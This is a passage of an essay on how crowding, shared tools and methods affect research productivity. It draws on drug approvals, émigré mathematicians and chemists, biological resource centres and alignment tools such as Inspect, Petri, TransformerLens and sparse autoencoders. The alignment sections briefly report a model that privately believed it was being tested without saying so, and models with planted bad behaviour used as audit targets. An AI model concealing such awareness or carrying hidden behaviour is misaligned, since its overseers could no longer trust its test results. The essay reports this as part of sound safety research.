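Easier approval may also have contributed to the increase since 2010, though one year's figures aren't enough to tell how much. In 2025 the FDA approved 24% of its new drugs through accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on an early sign that a drug will probably help, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run further studies to confirm the benefit. Counting all the programmes meant to speed up development or review, 72% of the new drugs went through at least one, but most of these programmes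 offer faster decisions or more advice without lowering the standard of proof.

The recovery is therefore modest evidence that new methods can reverse a decline. Genetics made one class of diseases easier to study, which seems to have helped stop a sixty-year fall. But drugs per dollar have stayed near their low point, and companies may work through the simplest genetic diseases as they once worked through infections. New drugs also did not become more original in 2025. BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) found that approvals of first-in-class drugs were level with 2024, whether defined by target, type of treatment or disease.

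The 2026 approvals also include drugs for more common conditions, such as obesity, high cholesterol and Parkinson's disease, and one for high blood pressure that patients take alongside the older drugs. Artificial intelligence might extend the recovery to more common diseases, but Scannell warned that companies that feed it results from unrealistic laboratory tests will only get wrong answers faster. He was more hopeful about companies that start with realistic biology and use AI to do more with it.

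### Drugs, life-years or papers

The trend in medical research productivity depends on what we count as effort and what we count as output. Between 1975 and 2006, the years of life saved per cancer research paper fell slightly, while the years saved per trial fell much more. If we counted papers as output instead of effort, the growth in publishing would look like progress.

Investors would have noticed the decline decades later than anyone counting new drugs. According to Scannell, financial returns on drug research stayed very good from the 1960s until about 2000 because profits grew along with research costs. Eroom's law implies that the number of new drugs per dollar fell about 20-fold over those four decades. In recent years, returns have probably been lower than the cost of capital.

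Drug counts also include things that few people would call new treatments. Three of the 46 approvals on the 2026 list are substances that make scans easier to read. The 2025 total includes a new version of Keytruda, a cancer drug already on the market. At the other extreme, covid-19 vaccines let billions of people return to normal life. Healthy years of life would be a better measure, but Scannell considers them impossible to count precisely, because drugs, diagnosis and surgery change together.

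Alignment research has no agreed equivalent of any of these measures. We can count its papers, but they may reflect effort rather than progress. Researchers can also record how often an AI model misbehaves in a test, which resembles the early signs that drug companies use for accelerated approval. Drug companies can later check whether the patients lived longer. But if the danger comes from AI systems that nobody has built yet, alignment researchers have no death rate to compare with their test results, and they might not get clear evidence that a test was misleading until a disaster happens.

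## Sudden arrivals of researchers in mathematics and chemistry

Scannell suspects that too many companies are pursuing the same cancer targets, but we can't confirm this from sixty years of drug approvals, because researchers and discoveries increased together. To separate the effects of crowding and depletion, we need a case where the number of researchers jumps while the problems stay much the same.

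Hundreds of Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States within a few years of the Soviet Union's collapse, and Jewish chemists fled there after the Nazis took power in 1933. These researchers left home for reasons unrelated to the prospects of American research. This makes the effect of crowding easier to see, because researchers usually join a field when its prospects are good, which can hide that effect. They also joined some fields and not others, so economists can compare the fields that received them with those that didn't.

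Suppose a field's workforce grows by 10% in one year, too quickly for anyone to use up many problems. Its output should grow by 10% if the crowding exponent λ is 1, by about 7% if λ is 0.75, and not at all if λ is 0. But immigrants also bring discoveries from home, which may make everyone more productive, so this comparison could make crowding look milder than it is.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

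Soviet mathematicians worked in near isolation for most of the period from 1922 to 1992. The authorities opened their letters from abroad and required them to get special permission to publish in foreign journals. As a result, they specialised in different subjects from the Americans. In the late 1980s, they wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 for every American paper on statistics.

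About 1,050 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, 336 of them to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) studied what happened to 29,392 mathematicians who were already working in the United States. They measured how closely each person's earlier papers matched the Soviet pattern across 63 fields. A specialist in integral equations would have a high overlap and a statistician a low one. They then compared how output changed after 1992 for mathematicians with high and low overlap, allowing for experience and each person's usual output.

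According to *Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2015), the newcomers increased the number of mathematicians in the United States by only 1.1%, but their output before they arrived equalled 3.4% of the American total. They went on to write about 12% of the papers in the ten fields most characteristic of Soviet mathematics, and less than 4% in the ten most characteristic of American mathematics.

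American mathematicians whose work overlapped with that of the Soviet mathematicians published less. Borjas and Doran measured overlap as a correlation, and an increase from 0 to 1 meant 0.133 fewer papers a year (standard error 0.036). The true value probably lies within two standard errors of an estimate. The papers published each year also received about 20 fewer citations (standard error 1.6).

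Over 17 years, the loss comes to about 2.2 papers, a third of what the average American mathematician published. Hardly anyone's work matched the Soviet pattern closely enough for a loss that large, though Borjas and Doran describe it as the average American's loss. The highest correlation with the Soviet pattern among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63. The average among thesis advisers was 0.09, which by the same estimate implies a loss of 0.2 papers over 17 years.

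The quarter of Americans with the greatest overlap also wrote fewer highly cited papers. They wrote about 18% fewer papers in the top tenth by citations (a coefficient of −0.204, standard error 0.032) and about 15% fewer in the top twentieth (−0.160, standard error 0.043). For the top hundredth, the estimated fall was 11%, but the true change could easily be zero.

Many of these mathematicians changed jobs. Going from no overlap to complete overlap raised the chance of moving to another institution by 17 percentage points (standard error 2.5). People who left a university that hired an émigré typically went to one that published 91% fewer mathematics papers. Complete overlap also raised the yearly chance of giving up publishing by about half (plausible range 26% to 80%). Among mathematicians with less than ten years' experience, that chance roughly tripled.

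### Did American mathematics grow?

The field could have gained even though established researchers lost. To check, Borjas and Doran used output between 1970 and 1991 to predict how much Americans would have published from 1992 to 1999 without the influx.

| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 | −1,047 (121) |
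| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +87 (127) |
| Americans with least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 | +353 (72) |
| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | −607 (190) |
| Americans and émigrés together | 9,482 | 9,245 | −236 (190) |

The émigrés published 371 papers a year in this period. For every 10 papers they wrote, Americans published about 16 fewer than predicted (plausible range 6 to 26). At face value, this is severe crowding, because the field gained several hundred excellent researchers but published no more papers than before.

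But the prediction may not be reliable enough to support that conclusion. It was 353 papers too low for the mathematicians hardly affected by the influx, so the method can be wrong by more than the 236 papers in the bottom row. A second calculation, which covers 1992 to 2008, gives a milder result. It estimates how much Americans would have published if overlap with Soviet work had made no difference after 1992. Americans published 149 fewer papers a year than that estimate, while the émigrés wrote 433, so the total rose by 284, with a standard error of 167.

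By this second estimate, Americans lost about 3 papers for every 10 by émigrés, but the plausible range runs from 11 lost to 4 gained, which is consistent with either complete displacement or none. Borjas and Doran reasonably conclude that there is no evidence that Soviet émigrés greatly increased the size of American mathematics, but the longer record doesn't show that the émigrés added nothing. The citation estimate is also inconclusive, with the total rising by about 1,400 a year and a standard error of about 2,400.

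Students with a Soviet adviser later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but only 3% of students had one. Students whose American advisers did Soviet-style research fared worse than before. Borjas and Doran roughly estimate a small net loss of about 0.03 papers per student per year.

### Fixed posts and limited attention

American mathematicians did learn from the newcomers. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help before he found a Soviet visitor who knew how to approach it. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Borjas and Doran accept that Americans gained new ideas but argue that shortages elsewhere outweighed the gain.

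Research posts were the clearest shortage. American mathematics departments that granted doctorates employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. At the 82 leading institutions, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused. An émigré who got a research post therefore usually took one that an American would otherwise have had. Borjas and Doran suggest that the Americans who missed out published less because they had more teaching to do, had fewer colleagues to learn from, or had gone to work on Wall Street.

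Journal space and readers' attention were also limited. Across the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger where more émigrés arrived, but also where mathematicians published in journals they shared with the rest of the world. If journals print a fixed number of papers, the count of published papers can't rise, no matter how many theorems people prove. Some of the crowding that Borjas and Doran found may therefore have been in publishing rather than discovery.

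In *Cognitive Mobility*, they set out a simple model of how posts matter. Output depends on the number of researchers, the stock of ideas, and capital, which includes faculty posts and computing resources. If the number of researchers rises by a small percentage m, and ideas grow in proportion, the marginal return changes by:

- (g − c) × m, if capital stays fixed
- g × m, once capital has grown in proportion

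Here g measures how strongly a larger stock of ideas raises everyone's productivity, and c measures how much output depends on capital. If g is 0.1, c is 0.3 and the number of researchers grows by 10%, the marginal return falls by about 2% at first, then rises to about 1% above its original level once posts and computers catch up. In the idea production function, λ would be 0.8 in the short run and 1.1 in the long run. So λ can vary within a subject, depending on whether funders add posts and equipment as people arrive.

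US federal funding for university research in mathematics fell slightly during the 1990s, after adjusting for inflation. The loss of citations associated with working in the same fields as the new arrivals was larger in 2000–2008 than in the 1990s. Academics who stop publishing for some years seldom return, so a temporary shortage of posts can permanently remove people from research.

Borjas and Doran found that many established American mathematicians responded by moving away from Soviet-style topics, and that new ones avoided them. Those who changed topic took longer to produce their next paper. The economists infer that competition in the crowded fields outweighed the benefit of new ideas, because otherwise few people would have accepted that delay. But a mathematician might also leave because jobs had become scarce, even if one more person could still have made useful discoveries there.

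Working directly with the newcomers seems to have helped. The most exposed Americans who wrote papers with émigrés saw neither a fall nor a rise in their highly cited work, but they may have been stronger mathematicians to begin with. In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran later studied the mathematicians who stayed behind. They report strong competition between people who worked on the same ideas, but benefits for those who collaborated with excellent researchers.

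### Chemists who fled Nazi Germany

The arrival of German chemists had a different result. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the removal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 had lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of them found work in the United States.

In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) measured the effect through patents, which are a good measure of invention in chemistry because chemists patent so much of what they invent. Of the 166 American patent classes in which German and Austrian professors had been active, they compared the 60 in which at least one émigré had a patent with the 106 in which only other German-speaking chemists had patents. They excluded the émigrés' own patents to measure only the effect on American inventors.

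Before 1933, American inventors received an average of about 149 patents a year in each émigré class and 218 in each comparison class. From 1933 to 1970, the averages were 287 and 249. After allowing for patents by foreigners, the age of each class and agreements between firms to pool patents, Moser and colleagues estimated that the émigrés' arrival added 75 patents per class per year (standard error 19), a rise of 31% with a plausible range of 16% to 47%. They kept this figure in the version they published in 2014.

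The émigrés may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. To address this, Moser and colleagues looked at the fields in which dismissed chemists, including those who never went to America, had patents before 1933. The chemists had chosen these fields before the dismissals, so they could hardly have been guided by which ones would later grow in the United States. Using only the part of the émigrés' choice of fields that these earlier patents predict, Moser and colleagues estimate a rise of 71%, with a plausible range of 23% to 118%.

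This estimate may be larger than the simpler one because prejudice had kept the émigrés out of the most promising fields, which would lower the simpler estimate. The chemical company DuPont, for example, rejected the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking "too Jewish".

Allowing each patent class its own pre-1933 trend weakens the results. Many estimates for single years are then too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although the years taken together still show an effect. The émigré classes also started with fewer patents, so some of their growth could have been catching up.

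The effect is also surprisingly large. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes adds up to 4,500 a year, counting a patent once for every class it belongs to. Only 13 of the émigré professors held American patents, 157 in total over five decades. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors' fields also indicate where a larger group of refugees worked, including at least 34 younger chemists. If so, the 31% is the effect of that whole migration, and we can't divide it by 26 to find what one chemist added.

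### New inventors instead of more productive ones

As in mathematics, the people already in the field did not become more productive. Moser and colleagues tracked 210,410 American inventors who had patents before 1933. Those who worked entirely in émigré fields were 0.7 percentage points less likely to receive a patent in a given year than those who worked entirely elsewhere (standard error 0.2). The estimate from the method based on dismissals is 2.2 points, which is implausibly large because the average inventor in the group had a 1.4% chance of a patent each year after 1933. Both gaps almost vanish without the adjustment for career stage, so the data show no gain for established inventors but don't establish a loss.

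The growth came from new people. After 1933, about 58 more inventors a year entered each émigré class than would otherwise have entered, a rise of 35%, with a standard error of 15 inventors. Three quarters of them had never held a patent in any of the 166 classes, so they had not moved from one branch of chemistry to another.

This may have happened through the émigrés' collaborators. Moser and colleagues found 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré. Together they had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, of which 83% were solely in émigré fields. The people who shared patents with those collaborators went from 131 patents to 1,529. Many of these inventors were probably just starting their careers in 1933, so their output would have grown anyway, but the concentration in émigré fields suggests that the émigrés influenced what they worked on.

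The number of entrants rose by 35% and the number of patents by 31%, so output grew roughly in line with entry. This suggests that chemistry could absorb many more inventors without much crowding. It isn't evidence that λ is above 1, because output per inventor doesn't seem to have risen. Society's gain also depends on what the new inventors would have done otherwise, which patents in these classes don't measure.

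Studies of university departments have found a similar pattern. In *Why Stars Matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl found that hiring a star scientist did not raise the output of existing colleagues overall. Output rose among colleagues in related areas but fell among those in unrelated areas. The main benefit was that the department later recruited better people. Waldinger found that German departments that lost scientists to the dismissals went into a long decline, which he attributed to weaker hiring afterwards rather than lower output from the colleagues who remained.

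### Attention in very large fields

Borjas and Doran's point about limited attention should matter more as a field grows. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations in years with 10,000 published papers and 16.7% in years with 100,000. The less-cited half's share fell from 44% to just over 20%.

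The most-cited papers also kept their places for longer in larger subjects. Chu and Evans compared each subject's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's list. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 in subjects with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000. They suggest that readers with too many papers to read judge new work by how it relates to famous work, and that new ideas arrive too fast for any of them to get enough attention to spread.

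They also used a measure of disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. The share of papers that were highly disruptive (in the top 5% on this measure) fell steeply with the size of the field:

| Papers a year | Share that were highly disruptive | Number that were highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
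| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The number of disruptive papers still rose. Growth from 1,000 papers to 10,000 added 272 of them, and growth from 10,000 to 100,000 added 240. If the number of disruptive papers measured progress, progress would be roughly logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in publishing adding about the same amount. A field a hundred times larger would make about seven times as much progress, but each extra paper would contribute far less.

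This is much weaker evidence of crowding than a sudden arrival provides, because fields usually get older as they get larger. In the *Supplementary Information* to their article, Chu and Evans controlled for the calendar year and for lasting differences between subjects. With these controls, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by only 0.09, compared with about 0.25 in the simple comparison. They acknowledge they can't rule out other causes.

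Citations are also an uncertain guide to progress. A 1976 paper on measuring tiny quantities of protein has been the most-cited article in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans admit that nobody would call the field stagnant. Biologists cite the paper because they use its method, which can still lead to new discoveries. Progress may also happen within small specialties, each with its own well-known papers, and data on whole subjects would miss it.

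### Which of these conditions alignment meets

Research posts in mathematics were nearly fixed, whereas a chemist could start patenting without taking anyone's place. Alignment probably lies between the two. AI companies and nonprofits can create posts whenever they have the money, which is harder for universities with a set number of professorships. But experienced mentors are scarce, and computing power may be too. If funders paid for more alignment researchers but not more computing power, the marginal return would fall under Borjas and Doran's model, even if plenty of good problems remained.

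The Soviet mathematicians and German chemists both brought knowledge that Americans lacked, but neither group made established researchers more productive overall. The new knowledge seems to have helped mainly through collaborators, students and recruits. A cryptographer who moves into alignment might also bring knowledge the field lacks. Someone who learned alignment from the field's reading lists would mostly know what its researchers already know, and would have to contribute in other ways.

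Established researchers may care about their own output, but anyone who wants AI systems to be safe should care about the output of the whole field. A newcomer who takes a post that another applicant would have filled adds only the difference between their work and that applicant's, while one who fills a post that would have stayed empty adds everything they produce.

Alignment has a few thousand researchers at most, which is small compared with the fields where Chu and Evans found the strongest effects. But artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in their data, and alignment researchers publish much of their work for the same readers. They may therefore have trouble getting attention for their papers even while their own field stays small.

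Timing could be the most important difference. Young American mathematicians felt the competition for jobs almost immediately, but the rise in chemical patents did not peak until the 1950s and early 1960s, two decades or more after the émigrés arrived. If powerful AI systems arrive within ten years, the harms of crowding from a sudden influx into alignment could come before then, while many of the benefits of training new people could come too late.

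## Shared tools in biology and in alignment research

American mathematicians fared worse after Soviet mathematicians arrived, partly because universities created hardly any new research posts. In a field that adds equipment along with people, a newcomer may contribute more than earlier recruits did.

Suppose a field's yearly output depends on its tools, T, and its number of researchers, S:

output = T^0.5 × S^0.7

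Tools include software, data, laboratory materials and computing power. The exponents are only illustrative, but they give a field where returns can fall or rise depending on what grows:

| Change | Output | Marginal return to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers double, tools stay the same | × 1.62 | × 0.81 |
| Tools double, researchers stay the same | × 1.41 | × 1.41 |
| Both double | × 2.30 | × 1.15 |

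As with research posts in mathematics, the crowding exponent λ depends on whether other inputs grow along with the number of researchers. Here λ is 0.7 if tools stay fixed, so each added researcher contributes less than the last. If tools grow in step with researchers, λ is 1.2, and doubling both more than doubles the field's output. To keep the marginal return to researchers constant, tools must grow by about 52% each time the number of researchers doubles.

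Tools and researchers are complements here, because more of one makes the other more productive. Not every tool has this effect. If output were T + S, a new tool would raise the total without changing how much one more researcher adds. Software that takes over a task may make some researchers more productive and leave others with less to do.

If a unit of tools costs as much as a researcher, this field gets the most from its budget by spending about 42% of it on tools. If it spends only 10% on tools, another dollar for tools adds more than six times as much as another dollar for researchers. Someone who joined such a field to build tools could therefore add far more than someone who joined to write papers.

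### Tools that serve everyone at a fixed cost

Unlike a microscope, which only one person can look through at a time, software can be used by any number of people at once. Suppose ten people working full time can maintain a program that makes everyone else 5% more productive. In a field of 100, the other 90 would produce as much as 94.5 people without the program, so the field would be better off without it. The program breaks even in a field of 210. In a field of 1,000, the other 990 would produce as much as about 1,040 people without the program, and each newcomer would add 5% more than they would without it.

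One such program raises the marginal return by 5% once. The return keeps rising only if the growing field keeps finding new tools worth building, and if their benefits outweigh the effects of crowding and depletion. A shared program can reduce crowding directly, because fifty groups don't each have to write their own.

Finding the ten people is difficult. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, point out that a researcher who checks knowledge and makes it accessible gets only a small share of the benefit. Such work will therefore be scarce unless someone funds it for everyone. They studied an institution that does this work for biologists, and measured how research changed when the institution took over materials that scientists had been sharing informally.

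### Libraries of living cells

Biologists who want to build on an experiment often need the cells the original scientists used. They can ask those scientists for them, but the scientists may be slow to reply or unwilling to help a rival, and the cells may be mislabeled. In the 1970s, Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that HeLa, a vigorous line of cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of other widely used cell lines. Their discovery cast doubt on decades of cancer research.

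Biological resource centres collect cells, microorganisms and DNA, check their identity, and send them to any qualified laboratory. When Furman and Stern wrote, the largest, the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia, held more than a million items and sent out more than 250,000 a year. It also keeps materials that have no obvious use yet. Scientists found the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* in a Yellowstone hot spring in the late 1960s and deposited it there. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that won him a Nobel Prize.

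A simple comparison would exaggerate the value of these centres, because scientists are more likely to deposit important materials. Furman and Stern therefore looked for deposits made for reasons other than importance. ATCC took over three entire collections of tumour and immune cells. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering gave up theirs in the early 1980s for lack of money, and the third moved in 1994 when its curator, Adi Gazdar, left the National Cancer Institute for a job in Texas. Other scientists could already get cells from all three collections, so the transfers changed how reliable and accessible the cells were.

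Furman and Stern tracked citations until 2001 to 108 of the papers that first described the cell lines, and to 108 control papers on similar subjects, mostly from the same journals and years. They compared the number of citations each paper received before and after the transfer with the number predicted by its age and the calendar year.

The papers received about 125% more citations per year after ATCC took over the cells. Other versions of the calculation gave increases from 57% to 135%. The method would overstate ATCC's effect if these papers were going to stay popular for longer anyway. When Furman and Stern allowed for a separate trend, the increase was 68%.

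Choosing the transfers carefully made a large difference. Papers with cells at ATCC had over 220% more total citations than the control papers. When the analysis separated out the effect of the transfer, these papers received 112% more citations a year even without it, and the transfer added a little over 70%.

The benefit also grew over time, from about 40% more citations in the years just after the transfer to more than 125% more after ten years. Citations to most papers decline within a few years, but scientists kept using these. The later figure may include some citations that the papers would have received anyway.

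### New users and more complex research

More citations could mean that scientists switched from one cell line to a similar one. Furman and Stern checked by looking at closely related papers by the same scientists, which often described the most likely substitutes. Citations to those papers rose too, so scientists don't seem to have abandoned the substitutes.

The transfers also brought in new users. The number of institutions citing a paper for the first time rose by 98%, and citations came from more new journals and countries. Citations from papers spanning several scientific subjects rose by more than 150%, while citations from single-subject papers fell slightly. Furman and Stern suggest that reliable materials matter most in complex projects, where a mistake about the cells could ruin a lot of other work.

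Papers with a moderate number of citations before the transfer gained more than the most cited papers, so a funder who preserved only the most famous materials would have missed much of the benefit. The gain was also somewhat larger for papers outside the leading journals, perhaps because scientists had been less sure they could trust the cells.

Furman and Stern then compared the cost of storing materials with the cost of new research. They assumed that adding one item to a collection costs $10,000, the top of a published range, and that new research costs $2,887 per citation, the lowest estimate they had. They also used the 68% increase instead of the larger ones. For a typical paper from a top-ten biology department, storage would bring about 17 extra citations over five years, at roughly $600 each. Depending on the paper, new research cost from three to more than ten times as much per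 citation as storage.

This suggests that biology was spending too little on shared materials, like the field that puts only 10% of its budget into tools. But it applies an estimate from three unusual collections to ordinary papers, whose materials few people may want. Furman and Stern also acknowledge that they have no direct measure of research productivity. The scientists who took up these cells would otherwise have worked on something else, and citations to the cells don't measure the value of that other work.

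They also did not test whether adding one more biologist became more useful. The new institutions suggest that shared materials made entry easier, but total output can rise while the marginal return falls.

### Cheaper access to engineered mice

The terms for using a tool may matter as much as its quality. Geneticists alter the genes of mice to study human diseases, and patent holders could limit how academics used and shared some of these mice. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, signed agreements that loosened the restrictions on certain kinds of these mice.

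*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked individual engineered mice to the papers that introduced them, then compared how follow-on research changed for mice covered by the agreements and for other mice. Growing interest in all engineered mice should have increased follow-on research in both groups, so a larger increase for the covered mice would suggest that easier access contributed.

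Follow-on research increased significantly for the covered mice, mostly from scientists who explored a wider range of questions. Murray and colleagues also found that new researchers entered. As with the chemists who fled Germany, much of the growth seems to have come from new people, not just from established ones producing more.

Free access to existing mice might have discouraged scientists from making new ones. Aghion's lecture slides on the study, *Économie de la science* (2016), give the reasoning in an argument for strong property rights. A line of research pays only once somebody completes the applied stage, so people may not begin one unless they can claim part of that payment.

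Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. In a 2009 draft, they had argued that openness can encourage early-stage research because it lets people start entirely new directions. Their finding about mice may not apply to every toolmaker. An academic who creates a mouse can gain a reputation when others use it, but a company that needs to sell access may stop making tools if it has to give them away.

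The mouse study is also more informative about crowding than a rise in output alone would be. Laboratories that ask different questions about a mouse are less likely to duplicate one another's work than laboratories that ask the same one. If better access spreads researchers across more questions, more people can join the field before the marginal return falls much.

### What alignment researchers share

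Alignment researchers have several tools that resemble these collections, though most are software. Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lets researchers write a test for an AI model without writing the code to run it. They supply the tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, and the program sends the tasks to the model and records what happens. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, automates more of the work by having one AI model play a user and try to draw bad behaviour out of another, while a third scores the conversation.

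Other tools help people look inside a model. A running language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers called activations. TransformerLens, a software library first written by the researcher Neel Nanda, lets people read and change these numbers. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a set of ready-made tools for interpreting the activations of its open Gemma models, and the website Neuronpedia lets people browse such results without writing code.

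All of these tools took work to build that newcomers don't have to repeat. Without them, a student who wants to test whether a model conceals information might spend months writing software before starting the test. The tools probably save the most time for people outside the big AI companies, who have fewer engineers to help them.

One sequence of releases shows how quickly researchers can build on shared methods. In 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. Another group posted a version more accurate in the model's early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, then combined that improvement with their own method of discarding noisy data. Their lens can directly replace the original. They released their code and finished lenses, and put a demonstration for an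 open model on Neuronpedia.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the new lens revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. This is a measured improvement in a tool, and the demonstration is a documented use of Neuronpedia, but we can't tell from either whether people who use the tools make faster progress in alignment research. Counts of downloads, citations and active users wouldn't show this either, since a researcher may use a program every day and learn no more than they would have with another one.

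The evidence on natural language autoencoders comes somewhat closer to showing an effect on research. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone, which works only if the description contains a good deal of information. The method helped Anthropic check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

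Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents that had to investigate a model with planted bad behaviour. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines, and could succeed without seeing the data that produced the behaviour. This shows that the tool helps with one well-defined task, but we don't know how much it helps when nobody has planted anything, or whether it makes an extra human investigator more or less useful. They released their training code and finished versions for popular open models, so other researchers can test this.

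### When everyone uses the same method

Attention in large fields already concentrates on a few famous papers, and a shared tool can also concentrate researchers on one method. Suppose 100 researchers choose between two methods, and each method's output is the square root of the number of people using it. If they split evenly, the field produces 14.1 units. A new tool then raises the output of one method by 20%. The field now produces the most, 15.6 units, when 59 people use that method and 41 use the other. If all 100 use it, the field produces only 12 units, less than it did before the tool existed.

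In this example, the tool does harm only if crowding is severe. The field still produces 14.5 units with 90 people on the improved method, and output falls below the original 14.1 only when about 94 people use it. The danger is greater if the popular method might not work. If it failed with 90 people on it, the field would produce only the 3.2 units that come from the ten people on the other method.

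The studies of cells and mice found the opposite of this narrowing. A likely reason is that scientists can use a mouse to test many different theories, whereas some alignment tools depend on one theory being right. Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders, is useful mainly if the autoencoders pick out the concepts that a model really uses. Inspect is more like a mouse, because it can run tests based on quite different assumptions.

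Shared tools of either kind can also spread mistakes. If a hundred teams rely on the same AI judge and it misses a subtle form of deception, their results will agree but be wrong. Cell collections reduce this risk by checking what they distribute, which proved necessary after HeLa cells contaminated other cell lines. Alignment tools need similar checks, and researchers do some of this checking when they compare the tools with simpler methods.

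### The rise of sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers originally hoped to understand a neural network by studying its neurons, the units that respond to patterns in the input. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

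A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rebuilds each list of activations, x, as a sum of fixed patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern the autoencoder has learned, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. There may be many thousands of patterns, but training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately while keeping almost all f values at zero. Researchers hope that each pattern will then match a single concept, such as a city or a kind of programming error.

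Researchers put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders. At one point, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to make them work on larger models and to study the autoencoders themselves. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls them the field's "hot topic" for a year and a half, and says that few researchers had rigorously compared them with standard methods. Most had instead measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations.

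*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods, with disappointing results. The autoencoders looked promising for several uses, such as detecting poor data and finding misleading correlations, but simpler methods gave similar results. The results do not rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. They compared them with linear probes, which use a weighted sum of a model's activations to answer a single question. The probes did better and used much less compute. After this and related work, the team announced in 2025 that it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

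Later evidence helps explain why good reconstruction had been misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from known features so they could count how many an autoencoder found. They report that three of the four leading designs reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variation, but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

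It is hard to say how much shared tools contributed to this concentration of effort, since early results and the theory of superposition would have attracted people anyway. Ready-made autoencoders made the method easier to adopt, but also easier to test, because a sceptic could compare them with probes without first training a large collection of autoencoders. Without open tools, fewer people might have used the method, but the field might have taken longer to notice its weaknesses.

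### Was the original problem easier than it looked?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the case for superposition had been wrong. He revisited an image-recognition circuit that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019. The circuit seemed to store information about cars among neurons for dogs, and it became the standard example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks that no later part of the network uses that information, and he knows of no second published example of the right kind.

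He reports that ordinary improvements to the design of the same image model made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. In Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function and about another 7% have two related functions, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model interpretable.

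Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed follow-up study, found that neurons respond sparsely, have short accurate descriptions and behave predictably. Cammarata is a co-author and the rest of the team also works at Goodfire, so this isn't independent support. The Information covered the research under the headline *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

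If Cammarata is right, many researchers left a promising approach because they misread a few early examples. The slow progress that followed would then be poor evidence that the field was depleted, because the wrong approach would have made the problem look harder than it was. A newcomer who went back to studying neurons could still find easy discoveries. Cammarata also blames weak tools for some of the original confusion. One program made a neuron's functions look unrelated because it used only the preceding text and missed that the neuron was predicting the next word.

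### New priorities at two companies

Google DeepMind's team changed its research approach as well as its view of autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its researchers now choose safety problems that suit their skills, try to solve them directly, and measure progress by experiment. A team that works this way should discover sooner when a popular method does no better than one that needs fewer resources.

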